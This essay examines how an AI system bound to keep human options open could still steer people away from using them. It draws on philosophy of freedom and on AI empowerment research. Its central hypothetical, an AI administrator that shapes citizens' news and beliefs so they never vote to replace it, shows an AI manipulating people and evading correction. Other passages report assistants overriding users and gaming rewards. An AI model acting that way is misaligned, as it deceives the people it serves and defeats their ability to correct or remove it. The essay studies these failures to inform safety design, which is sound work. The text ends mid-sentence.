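# Options that stay open but are never taken: how shaping beliefs and desires can defeat a mandate to preserve human choice

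## How an option can stay open and go unused

An option-preservation mandate is a rule or objective that requires an AI system to keep a wide range of future choices available to people. The idea has most appeal for superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than the best humans, because they could carry out almost any goal their makers gave them, including a mistaken one.

People have good reason to expect mistakes when they design an ideal society. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that writers since Plato have described ideal societies that look dystopian now, and that today's designs would probably strike later generations the same way. A system that kept options open would give people a chance to notice and correct the error, whereas one with a fixed goal would build the design anyway. Forethought's *How to Make the Future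 Better* lists practical steps, including delaying decisions about who governs space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary.

*Viatopia* treats open options as only one of several things that help a society steer itself well. Its provisional list also includes people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, and public deliberation in which better arguments win over time. A mandate that covers only options leaves the others to chance or to the system.

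Suppose a society has handed its public administration to an AI system, under a charter that lets citizens vote every year on whether to replace it. The ballot is secret, the count is honest, and the system would give up its powers the next morning if it lost, but it never does. It also supplies the news summaries, the school materials and the reports on its own performance. Over a generation, the arguments against it have disappeared from public discussion, and nobody now sees a reason to vote for a change.

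This administrator has done everything its mandate literally requires. An option is *formally available* to people if some action open to them would bring it about, whether or not they know of it or want it. *Uptake* is their actual use of the option. A rule that protects formal availability leaves a loophole because it does not limit what the system does to uptake. Philosophers disagree about whether people become less free when they stop wanting an option, but the practical problem remains on either view, because a right to correct mistakes does not correct any while it goes unused.

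### From existence to uptake

Between the clause in the charter and a new administrator stand several conditions, and each must hold for enough people at the same time.

1. The option exists: the charter provides for the vote, and the result binds.
2. People know of it, and it comes to mind when something goes wrong.
3. They believe it would work, so that a vote for change would count and a successor could run the hospitals.
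4. They want it.
5. They learn that enough others want it too.
6. They act together, in the same election and for the same alternative.

The mandate secures the existence of the option. Everything after that depends partly on what is in people's heads.

The administrator can make people less aware of their options by influencing what they pay attention to. It can put the vote, and the failures that might prompt people to use it, low in the daily summary, beneath matters that people find more interesting, without hiding either. It can also influence people's beliefs so that they are less confident that a handover would go well. Citizens who have read many forecasts of chaos after a handover may keep the administrator even if they dislike it.

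Beliefs about other people can also keep an option from being used. In *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, the media scholar John Wihbey (2024) notes that citizens often misstate their preferences to fit in, and reveal their true ones only when they see others doing the same. If citizens learn about each other's opinions mostly through one system, most of them could be discontented while each thinks they are alone.

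Influence on desire removes a person's wish to take the option. In *Power* (2021), the political theorist Steven Lukes restated his 1974 argument that A exercises power over B by making B act unwillingly, but also by shaping what B wants. He thought shaping wants was more effective because it prevents conflict from starting. People may accept their position because they can't imagine an alternative, see it as natural and unchangeable, or have come to value it.

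Modest losses of support at successive steps are enough to leave an option unused. Suppose that replacing an administrator needs the votes of half of all adults, and that 70% would favour it if they knew the facts. If a fifth of those people never hear of the failure that would have persuaded them, 56% remain. If a fifth of the remainder stay at home because they think the vote is futile, only 45% vote for replacement and the administrator stays, although nobody has changed their mind about what good administration looks like.

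An administrator could also lead fewer people to choose the alternative by accurately showing that it is worse, so a workable rule has to distinguish manipulation from honest influence.

### Removal votes that seldom remove anyone

Removal votes would also keep failing if the administrator were good at its job. In American judicial retention elections, for example, voters decide whether to keep a sitting judge, with no rival on the ballot, and they nearly always do. Colorado voters kept 1,898 of the 1,914 judges who stood between 1990 and 2024, or 99.2%, according to the Colorado Office of Judicial Performance Evaluation's *2024 Judicial Performance Evaluation Statistical Report*.

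That figure alone doesn't show whether the public is contented or inattentive. In Colorado, however, official commissions rate judges before the vote. Voters removed 5 of the 1,874 judges rated favourably and 11 of the 27 rated unfavourably, or about 41%. So at least some voters use the option when they have grounds to, though the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratings, since a judge bad enough to earn a poor one may also attract bad press. The other 16 judges with unfavourable ratings kept their seats, which suggests that the published warning did not get enough voters through the remaining steps.

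Retention elections in November 2026 followed the same pattern. *Despite being targeted by conservatives, voters keep Utah Justice Jill Pohlman* (Gehrke, 2026) reported from early returns that the only judge trailing, out of nearly five dozen, had a negative evaluation, while close to 80% of voters backed a justice whom conservative Republicans had attacked. *Every Cook County circuit judge wins retention, but voter scrutiny is growing* (Herzog, 2026) reported that all 61 judges on the ballot in the Illinois county kept their seats, but a record 19 received less than 70% support. A count of removals would not show that shift. An option that has long gone unused can also still be used. Ballotpedia (2025), an online encyclopedia of American politics, counts only nine state supreme court justices who have lost a retention vote since 1990, three of them in Iowa in 2010.

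Inferring consent from silence is no safer. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had argued that if an observer finds no conflict, open or hidden, the observer must presume that people agree with the existing order. Lukes replied that this rules out a manipulated consensus by definition. But he then has to say what people's real interests are when they don't express those interests themselves, and he insisted that such claims must rest on hypotheses that evidence could refute. Low uptake alone therefore can't show whether people freely declined an option. Someone has to find out what they would choose with better information. Colorado's figures help because voters there had an assessment from someone other than the judge.

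### Epistemic capture

The administrator's citizens have no such assessment. One name for their predicament is epistemic capture, a phrase Wihbey applied to AI in 2024 in a somewhat different sense. By "epistemic capture or lock-in" he means the result of a feedback loop in which AI continually mediates what people consider true, interesting and useful, and so reinforces past ideas and preferences. He imagines a region without newspapers where entrepreneurs launch an AI news service. The service selects and frames the stories, residents adjust their opinions and conduct, and the service then gathers its next stories from what the residents do. In *AI and Epistemic Risk*, a conversation with Hendrix (2024), he said that AI conditions people to believe something, they behave accordingly, and their behaviour feeds back into the model.

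Wihbey's deeper concern is with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. Alignment assumes that the systems did not produce those values. If AI has substantially shaped human values, he argues, AI ends up aligning with itself.

Epistemic capture is used here in a narrower sense, to mean a condition in which the sources people use to form and check beliefs depend on the party whose conduct they need to judge. It can occur without a feedback loop or AI. For example, a newspaper that would close without government advertising might qualify. Heavy reliance on AI does not by itself amount to capture. Someone who asks a chatbot about recipes and tax law all day is dependent on it, but capture begins when the same chatbot, or one under the same control, is also their main source on whether the chatbot deserves trust.

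Dependence on AI can still create conditions in which open options go unused. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns that large populations may come to form their beliefs through a small number of AI systems, and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes the risk of "monocultures" that favour the same ways of gathering and weighing evidence. In a monoculture, a citizen who checks a news summary against a search engine and then a chatbot may in effect be consulting the same source three times.

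Capture damages epistemic autonomy, which is a person's ability to form, test and revise beliefs through their own reasoning and through sources they can choose and check. The definition includes sources because hardly anyone can judge a government or a large AI system by reasoning alone. *Polistemics* (2026), which evaluates language models as go-betweens in politics, uses the related term "epistemic agency" for the ability to form, hold and revise beliefs independently.

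### What an objective leaves out

Whether a system exploits the loophole depends on what it optimises. Four terms from the study of learning systems make this easier to follow.

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the problem needs. For the administrator, it would include the charter and the condition of the hospitals, but it would include citizens' beliefs and desires only if the designers chose to model them.

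A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each possible action. Training amounts to a search for a good policy. People have policies in this sense too. For example, a model of how citizens vote under different circumstances is a model of their policy.

A *reward* is a number that scores a single step, such as one point for each patient the hospitals treat on time. Designers can write the scoring rule by hand or derive it from people's ratings.

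An *objective* is the quantity the policy should maximize, commonly the sum of rewards over a long period. An action that earns a high reward now can therefore be a poor choice if it leads to bad states later.

The administrator's state can be split into *w*, the world outside people's heads, and *m*, what people believe, notice and want. One possible objective is the reward for good administration plus a bonus *B*(*w*), which grows with the number of future states that citizens could bring about by some course of action. A score like *B* is called a reachability measure because it depends on which future states people can reach from the present one. Since *B* does not depend on *m*, the administrator earns the same bonus whether the electorate is curious or incurious, as long as the ballot boxes work.

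That omission gives the administrator no motive to make anyone incurious. Any such motive comes from the other part of the objective. If good administration is easier to deliver when citizens are contented and predictable, and influencing them takes little effort, then the best policy includes making them so, and the bonus does nothing to discourage it. Such an objective has an influence incentive, meaning that changing people's beliefs or preferences is part of the best way to score well.

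### Satisfied intentions and depleted agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this can happen even when a system does exactly what people intend. In their account, an intent-aligned system picks the action it expects a person to rate most highly, given that person's goal. It can win approval by finding a better solution or by getting the person to ask for something simpler. Because human problems are complicated, the second will often be easier. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they are not.

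In their simulations, a simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four actions that give the same number of points on average: 1 point every time, 4 points a quarter of the time, 10 points a tenth of the time, or 100 points one time in a hundred. An AI adviser watches and estimates which action is best. Although no action is better on average, the adviser ranks them first 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively, because chance moves the estimates for some actions more than for others.

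Mitelut and colleagues then ran a version, with smoother payoffs, in which the person's values can change. When only random events push the values up and down, the person keeps choosing all four actions at similar rates. When the adviser's suggestions also raise the value of the suggested action, by just 1/200 of the size of the random influence, the person's choices converge on one action. This is partly because small nudges in one direction accumulate, while random pushes mostly cancel. Ten thousand random pushes of size 1 typically leave a net shift of about 100, and ten thousand nudges of 1/200 add up to 50. The nudges also go to whichever action already looks best.

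The person also collects considerably more reward than without the adviser, so anyone who measured satisfaction would count this as a success. Mitelut and colleagues call the outcome a loss of options, but all four actions remain open through the last step, so in the terms used above it is a collapse in uptake.

The result depends on the assumption that every suggestion makes an action more valuable to the simulated person, who has no friends, no second adviser and no capacity for boredom or suspicion. The simulation shows that weak, steady influence can be enough to narrow what someone chooses. It provides no evidence of how strongly real systems influence real people, and it falls well short of establishing the paper's general claim that intent-aligned systems converge on the loss of human agency.

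Mitelut and colleagues argue that agency has to be a separate and primary goal. Some may object that people want to keep control of their lives, so a system that understood their intentions would protect that control anyway. Mitelut and colleagues seem right on this point, because a system can weaken the wish for control, and a safeguard that depends on people's wishes lasts only as long as those wishes.

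Their remedy is harder to accept. They define a person's agency as a sum over the goals available to that person, *F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₖ), where *f* scores each goal by its contribution to long-term well-being and how achievable it is. The system then maximises expected approval plus a term for future agency, which penalises any action that lowers a goal's score, even if other goals gain. The penalty can be large enough to outweigh any economic benefit. But a goal that people have merely stopped wanting could keep its full score under this definition, in which case the system could steer people away from the goal without penalty.

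Someone also has to calculate *f* for everyone an action affects, far into the future. Mitelut and colleagues concede that a perfect calculation may be intractable and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting checklist. They want AI systems, not humans, to do more and more of the evaluation because people are poor judges of their own agency. In the society with the annual vote, the administrator would then certify that its own influence had left the citizens able to choose, and the citizens would have no independent way to check.

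## Isaiah Berlin's open doors: does losing the wish for an option reduce freedom?

The citizens who never vote out their administrator have kept every option, but whether they are still free depends on what freedom is. The Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave two answers. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he treated people as unfree to the extent that others stop them from doing what they want. This has the awkward result that a slave could become free either by escaping or by ceasing to want anything his master forbids. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who had been a slave, taught something close to the latter.

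Berlin withdrew the definition in his 1969 introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty*. In a passage that Jon Elster quotes in *Sour grapes* (1982), he wrote that if freedom were measured by satisfied desires, he could free people by "conditioning them into losing the original desire". Learning to want less might make a slave happier or safer, but not freer. For Berlin, freedom depends on how many doors are open, how open they are and how much they matter, whether or not anyone wishes to go through them, so someone who stays at home all day with every door open is as free as an energetic neighbour.

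If we measure freedom by counting open doors, the slave cannot become free by giving up his desires. But the count also stays the same when someone else removes the desire. Suppose a government issues passports to everyone who asks, but spends twenty years teaching its citizens that foreign travel is contemptible, until few of them apply. By Berlin's corrected standard, they are as free to travel as before. Berlin hated manipulation, and wrote in his 1958 lecture that steering people towards goals they cannot see denies their humanity. But this is an objection to how the government treats its citizens, and doesn't show that they have fewer open doors.

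The count of open doors also depends partly on what people want. In a footnote to the lecture, Berlin said that the extent of a person's freedom depends partly on how important each possibility is in that person's plan of life, and on the value society puts on it. He expected such weighing to give only a rough impression, although AI researchers have since built numerical measures of options. If a government first persuaded citizens to stop caring about foreign travel and then closed the border, it would seem to take little freedom from them. Using the weights from before the campaign would prevent this, but people also change their plans for good reasons, and the old weights would ignore those changes too.

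### The doorkeeper

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2011 that Berlin should have gone further. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which holds that people are unfree if they depend on a master's goodwill, however kind the master is. His argument concerns a choice between two doors, A and B.

1. Suppose freedom required only that the door a person prefers be open.
2. Someone who wants B and finds it shut would be unfree, but could become free by coming to prefer A.
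3. Nobody becomes free just by adapting to a shut door. So both doors must be open, as Berlin said.
4. Now suppose that open doors are enough, and that a doorkeeper is inclined to shut B. The person flatters him until he leaves it open.
5. By Berlin's standard, the person has become free by fawning. Pettit finds this as absurd as becoming free by adapting.
6. So freedom requires that no doorkeeper have the power to shut doors at will, however friendly he may be.

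Pettit's argument depends on adapting and flattery being more alike than they are. Adapting leaves door B shut, whereas flattery gets it opened, so Berlin could say that the flatterer has gained a real option, though he had to humiliate himself to get it. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend measuring freedom by options, add that the flatterer is still less free than other people because he cannot both use door B and refuse to grovel. This explains much of what is wrong with the flatterer's position, but it explains less when the doorkeeper is so reliably kind that nobody has to flatter him. In that case, Pettit can still object that people depend on the doorkeeper.

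A doorkeeper who never closes a door but could do so fails Pettit's condition, whether or not he also shapes what people want. The administrator in the society with the annual vote would step down if it lost. But if nobody could force it to, its citizens depend on its goodwill, and Pettit would call them unfree even if it had never influenced their opinions.

Suppose instead that courts and engineers could remove the administrator against its will, so that its only power is to influence what people want. Pettit's conclusion about doorkeepers then doesn't apply. His argument can be extended, since if people cannot free themselves by giving up a desire, nobody else can free them by taking it away. But this shows only that the administrator has made nobody freer, not that anyone is less free than before.

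Pettit has another premise that would close the gap. In *Republicanism* (1997), he counts the deceptive or non-rational shaping of people's beliefs or desires as interference, alongside force and threats. An administrator that could manipulate people at will would then dominate them even if it left every option open. But the argument now depends on distinguishing manipulation from honest persuasion, and the ranking of items in a news summary can be hard to classify as either. Every item may be true, and a reader can't easily tell whether a government failure was ranked ninth because it was minor or because the administrator wanted it overlooked.

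### The fox and the grapes

Elster approached the matter through the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them. Utilitarians, who judge arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants, would therefore find no loss in keeping the grapes from him. The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book *Sour Grapes* argues that if preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so satisfaction could not help us choose.

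An adaptive preference is one that people form in response to restricted or discouraged options. Elster used the term more narrowly, for preferences formed by an unconscious process that relieves the strain of wanting what is out of reach. He distinguished this process from several others that can look the same from outside.

| Process | How it differs from sour grapes |
|---|---|
| Learning | A farm labourer tries city life and likes it. Sending him back to the country would not by itself undo the change. |
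| Precommitment | A couple marry so that neither will leave on a whim. Their preference causes the restriction. |
| Manipulation | Other people deliberately produce the change. |
| Character planning | A person sets out to want less, as the Stoics advised. |
| Wishful thinking | An employee who misses a promotion decides that his bosses fear his ability. He misjudges the situation, whereas sour grapes would make him think the job not worth having. |

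Elster used these distinctions to reply to Berlin. He agreed that conditioning by someone else, which is manipulation, makes nobody free. But a person who deliberately trains herself to want only what she can have might be free in the Stoic sense. He therefore proposed that being free means being free to do everything one *autonomously* wants to do. He admitted that he had no criterion for autonomous wants, so the definition leaves its central term unexplained.

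Elster offered a partial test. If someone wants to do something and knows they are free to do it or not, a lack of alternatives cannot explain the want. An option-preservation mandate guarantees the freedom to do otherwise, so by this test the contentment of the administrator's citizens cannot be sour grapes, as long as they know the vote is real.

The test depends heavily on people knowing what they are free to do. Elster suggested that in societies with little social mobility, people expect even less mobility than there is, and that their preferences may adapt to the situation as they perceive it. An administrator could therefore produce adaptive preferences without removing any option, for example by convincing citizens that voting is futile. Even when citizens know exactly what they are free to do, the test rules out only adaptation, not manipulation, which Elster condemned separately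 as a violation of autonomy.

He also tentatively proposed treating it as a sign of adaptation when a person's strict preference between two things reverses after the available options change. An observer could look for such a reversal without knowing how the preference arose. A fox who gives up on grapes may become indifferent between fruits, but if he preferred raspberries to strawberries before, he should not now prefer strawberries. In another of Elster's examples, a free civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside, he would rather be a guard than either a prisoner or a free civilian. This test works only when the available options change, so it can't detect influence on people whose options stay the same.

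Elster thought that autonomy could be worth some unhappiness. He imagined that industrialisation in Britain had raised people's wants faster than their means. In an invented numerical version of his example, satisfaction totals 10 before the change. Afterwards, people rate their new life at 6, the old one at 4 and a more prosperous industrial life at 9. They are less satisfied than their grandparents were but would not go back. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to prefer the old society, with its 10, to the new one, with its 6. Elster rejected that verdict because it implies that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. A designer who measured an administrator by its citizens' contentment would make the same mistake.

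### Wants formed under hardship

The economist Amartya Sen took a real example from a 1944 survey, in which the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked widows and widowers about their health the year after the Great Bengal Famine. As Lukes reports Sen's figures, 48.5% of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, against 2.5% of the widows, although women were considerably more deprived of food and care. No widows called their health "indifferent", while 45.6% of the widowers did. Sen objected that anyone relying on a utilitarian calculation would endorse this distortion, because they would find little dissatisfaction to relieve.

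The figures show that complaints can be a poor guide to deprivation, but not why the widows complained so little. They may have had lower expectations for their health, or thought it improper to complain to a surveyor. Only some of the possible explanations involve a change in what they wanted.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Indian women in more detail. One, whose husband drank and beat her, had no sense that he was wronging her. Another did heavy labour at a brick kiln and thought it natural that women there were never promoted or allowed to learn the skills men learned. Nussbaum also reported that members of women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh soon stopped approving of traditions of deference they had once thought good. This is better evidence of adaptation than the survey, because the women's own judgement changed with their circumstances. However, women who join such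 groups may have been readier than most to change their minds.

All these women lived with severe restrictions. Their cases support the claim that people can come to want less when their options are restricted, but provide less evidence about people who keep their options and lose interest in them.

### Power without conflict

Lukes's theory also applies to open doors, because it concerns power and does not depend on how many options a person has. He distinguished three views of power. On the one-dimensional view, power appears when people openly disagree and one side wins the decision. The two-dimensional view adds control of the agenda, which keeps grievances from reaching a decision. The three-dimensional view adds the shaping of wants. In all three, A has power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. The government that made travel contemptible may therefore have exercised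 power over its citizens, whether or not it reduced their freedom.

Elster doubted that rulers could induce resignation or admiration on purpose. He held that both are among the mental states that arise only as by-products of other things, so trying to induce them is self-defeating. He also thought that the benefit to rulers could explain people's resignation only if some feedback mechanism connected the two. His simpler explanation was that people resign themselves because frustration is hard to bear.

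Lukes answered that it was far from obvious that rulers cannot instil such states deliberately, that power need not be deliberate, and that feedback mechanisms may exist. He drew on John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1869 that men wanted women to be willing slaves and had used the whole of women's education to make them so. Lukes has the stronger argument. Advertisers and propagandists instil desires on purpose, with mixed success, and the news service that Wihbey imagined, which learns from the residents it has influenced, is the sort of feedback mechanism that Elster asked for.

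The political scientist James Scott raised a different challenge, denying that most oppressed people accept their position. He argued that slaves and peasants feign deference in public and criticise their masters in private, so what looks like consent is mostly prudence. Lukes replied that Scott had drawn his evidence from brutally coercive societies, where pretence is most likely, and that pretence and real acceptance can exist in the same person.

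Scott did allow exceptions, including one for places, such as some prisons and thought-reform camps, where the authorities have abolished every setting in which subordinates can talk freely. This suggests that in the society with the annual vote, citizens' silence at the ballot is better evidence that they are content if they discuss the administrator out of its sight, through channels it does not run.

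### Who may question a stated want

Adapting one's desires to circumstances is often sensible. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which appears in Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016), by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain. *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) argues against Elster that adjusting desires to what is possible need not conflict with autonomy or rationality. Donald Bruckner goes further and holds that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. He would judge them by the person's own appraisal, so a runner who takes up swimming after a knee injury, and on reflection is glad of it, has no preference that needs correcting.

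Bruckner's standard respects people, but it is weakest where someone has shaped both a person's preference and their appraisal of it. Citizens who have learned from the administrator what good government looks like will approve of their own contentment. Bruckner's test needs the condition Lukes had attached to claims about real interests, that people should choose independently of the power others hold over them.

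Serene Khader, who writes on the ethics of development work, objects to treating people with adaptive preferences as if they lacked autonomy. A woman who accepts a restriction may be shrewdly giving up one good to secure another that matters more to her. Khader is concerned only with preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that people formed in bad conditions, and that they would probably revise in better ones. Even then, she thinks outsiders should deliberate with the people concerned rather than decide for them. Lukes concedes that talk of "false consciousness" sounds patronising, but maintains that nobody can identify power over desires without some standpoint outside those desires.

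Berlin's defenders have good reason to keep his definition, because a freedom that changed with people's moods would be useless as a standard for governments. But they have to accept that a society can keep all its freedom in his sense and still lose the ability to correct a mistake. Critics of adaptive preferences have to accept that contentment is not evidence of manipulation. They need to show how the wish for an option disappeared, which they can do without claiming to know what people ought to want. They can then ask for independent sources of information and private places to talk, but if the citizens still vote to keep the administrator, the critics have to accept the result.

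## Assistants trained to maximise human empowerment: what the measure counts

Berlin expected only a rough impression of people's options, weighted by how much each option matters. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed an exact measure without those weights. They wanted a quantity that any animal or machine could try to increase when it had no particular task. They noticed that sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person in much the same way, by giving each more options later. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow.

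Information here means a reduction in uncertainty. One bit is what someone gains from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a friend is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, you can find her with three such questions, because each answer rules out half of the remaining rooms. The uncertainty about where she is, called entropy, is therefore 3 bits. In general, entropy is *H*(*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*.

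*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action *A* and the state *S* that follows, it is

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*),

where *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. Suppose a person sets a light switch up or down at random. If the lamp obeys the switch, anyone who knows the switch's position also knows whether the lamp is on, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp flickers at random whatever the person does, it is 0.

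Mutual information also depends on how the person behaves. Someone who leaves a working switch up all day creates no uncertainty about the lamp, so the result is again 0. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure what an agent could do, so they took the maximum over every possible way of choosing actions:

𝔈 = max *I*(*A*; *S*), over all distributions *p*(*a*).

A distribution *p*(*a*) assigns a probability to each action. For a plan of several steps, *A* is the whole sequence of actions and *S* is the state at the end. Engineers use the same formula to find the most information a noisy telephone line can carry.

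### Eight doors, with and without labels

Suppose a visitor stands in a corridor with eight doors, each leading to a different room, and can go through one of them. Mutual information is highest if she picks each door with probability 1/8. All eight rooms are then equally likely, so *H*(*S*) is 3 bits, and the choice of door determines the room, so *H*(*S* | *A*) is 0. Her empowerment is therefore log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, show that whenever each action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. If someone bricks up four of the doors, the visitor's empowerment falls to 2 bits.

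Suppose someone removes the labels from the doors. The visitor wants the library but doesn't know which door leads there, so her chance of finding it on her first try drops from certainty to one in eight. Her empowerment is still 3 bits, because each door leads to the same place as before. The formula uses the distribution of actions that carries the most information, and doesn't measure whether she can pick the door she wants.

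False labels are worse than no labels. The table is based on three assumptions: visitors are equally likely to want each room, they trust any labels they see, and each false label names a room behind some other door.

| | True labels | No labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Information that the room reached carries about the room wanted | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
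| Chance of reaching the room wanted | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the quantity in the middle row goal revelation. It falls when the labels disappear but not when they are false, because an observer who knew the false scheme could still work out what each visitor had wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that such relabelling never changes goal revelation, even when it reduces every chance of success to zero. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) point out in *First Contact* that shuffling the keys on a keyboard would make it hard to type on but leave the mutual information between keystrokes and characters unchanged, because each key would still produce one character.

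Empowerment takes some account of what people can perceive, because Klyubin and colleagues count only the effects that an agent can sense. A neurosurgeon may see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result. However, the condition concerns what people notice after they act, so it is met when a visitor goes through the wrong door and sees that she is in the boiler room.

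Salge and colleagues describe a variant that comes closer to what is missing by averaging over the situations an agent cannot tell apart. To a visitor who thinks every arrangement of the rooms is equally likely, each door leads to each room with probability 1/8, so the variant gives her 0 bits. But if a designer scored people's options by their own beliefs about the world, a system could raise the score by changing those beliefs, for example by convincing the visitor that the bricked-up doors still led somewhere.

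### Helping without guessing the goal

Designers of assistants are drawn to empowerment because an assistant that infers what someone wants may guess wrong, whereas one that increases the person's control does not have to guess. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added a weighted estimate of the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward. They first tested this with a simulated person trapped by heavy blocks in the centre of a grid. An assistant that increased empowerment got the person to the goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates also always succeeded, in 2.57 steps on average, when the true goal was one of the two. When it wasn't, the success rate fell to 55%. The assistant sometimes put a block on the goal itself, and the person then waited beside it and gave no further clues.

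Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which players use thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person shared the controls with two AI copilots, one at a time, for 50 rounds each, without knowing how the copilots differed. Neither copilot could see the landing site, but the one whose reward included the empowerment bonus had learned to steady the craft. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with that copilot and 17% of the time with the ordinary one.

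This is good evidence that the bonus helped, but the bonus wasn't strictly empowerment, which takes too long to compute during a game. Du and colleagues instead simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the final positions spread. The players also rated their control higher with this copilot (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they asked.

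When the empowerment bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. The bonus probably favoured hovering because a craft in the air can still reach more places than one that has landed. The copilot kept the pilot's options open by preventing the pilot from landing, which was the option that mattered.

### Measuring what people actually do

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, dropped the maximum from the formula. Their *effective empowerment* is the mutual information between what a person actually does and the states that follow, added up over time, with later steps counting for less. An assistant can estimate this more easily because it needs data only on actual behaviour. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative kitchen game, with a simulated cook in place of a real person. In a cramped kitchen, the pair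 scored 91 with this measure, compared with 69 when the assistant moved at random and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method.

Effective empowerment does depend on which options people take. A visitor who always takes the first door scores 0, even if all eight doors open. In the society with the annual vote, an electorate certain to keep its administrator would also score 0 for the ballot. This seems to close the loophole, but low uptake is as ambiguous here as it was in the judicial elections. A visitor who goes to the library every day because she loves it also scores 0, while one who wanders through unlabelled doors at random scores the full 3 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note more generally that maximising this kind of information requires random behaviour, which people who pursue a goal tend to avoid.

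Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward a person obtains. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. A system that narrowed what people want would break that assumption.

Their model also gives the person and the assistant the same view of the world, so it cannot represent someone who knows less than the assistant. They warn that an assistant able to restrict the information in its own observations might do so to earn undeserved reward. The warning does not cover an assistant that restricts what the person sees, which is the greater danger for the administrator's citizens. They also point out that maximising options can conflict with what people want. New parents, for example, have fewer places they can go on holiday, but people don't want an assistant to obstruct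 parenthood for that reason.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help people write software. They reasoned that when a programmer's next words are predictable, writing them gives the programmer little influence over the result. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where a real choice begins. To train it, they took one language model's attempted solutions to 4,138 competitive programming problems, cut each at a random point, and taught the assistant to continue with the longest passage that a different language model rated as sufficiently probable.

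Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with an untrained one that could write at most 20 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one. Programmers accepted 8.08% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the untrained one's. They also deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained assistant, and 78% said they would rather use it.

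In quarter-hour sessions on a programming puzzle, people evidently liked an assistant that stopped at the right point. But the training relied on predictability, and people can be predictable for different reasons. If a programmer always uses the same software library, the assistant would learn to fill in its name, whether the programmer chooses it because it is the best one or because the assistant has suggested it so often that no other comes to mind.

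### Influence over what, and for whom

An empowerment score also depends on which effects it includes. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot can offer a person one of two control panels. The first has seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. At each of three steps she can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second panel lets her attain one of four goals at any one of the three steps, or no goal at all, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment gives her the first panel, and adding more switches to it widens the gap without limit.

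They built the example to make the measure fail. In 50,000 random situations without useless switches, they found that empowerment and goal revelation usually rose and fell together, though the same situation scored highest on both only 58% of the time. But useless switches are easy to supply. An administrator could let its citizens rearrange their news pages in thousands of ways while every arrangement drew on the same reports.

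Increasing one person's empowerment can also reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes and was rewarded only for helping the user. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of the grids, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49% to 96%, with the highest rate when they could freeze the bystander in place. In some grids the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because a rescue would not have helped the user.

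Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 grids where the original assistant had done harm, the bystander gained in 52% and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. A total can rise while some people lose most of their influence, so a mandate to keep humanity's options open has to specify whose options count, and how much.

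### Penalties for closing off options

Two related measures come from research on side effects, meaning damage that a system does on the way to its goal, such as knocking over a vase while fetching coffee. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, score how easy it is to get from a state *x* to a state *s*:

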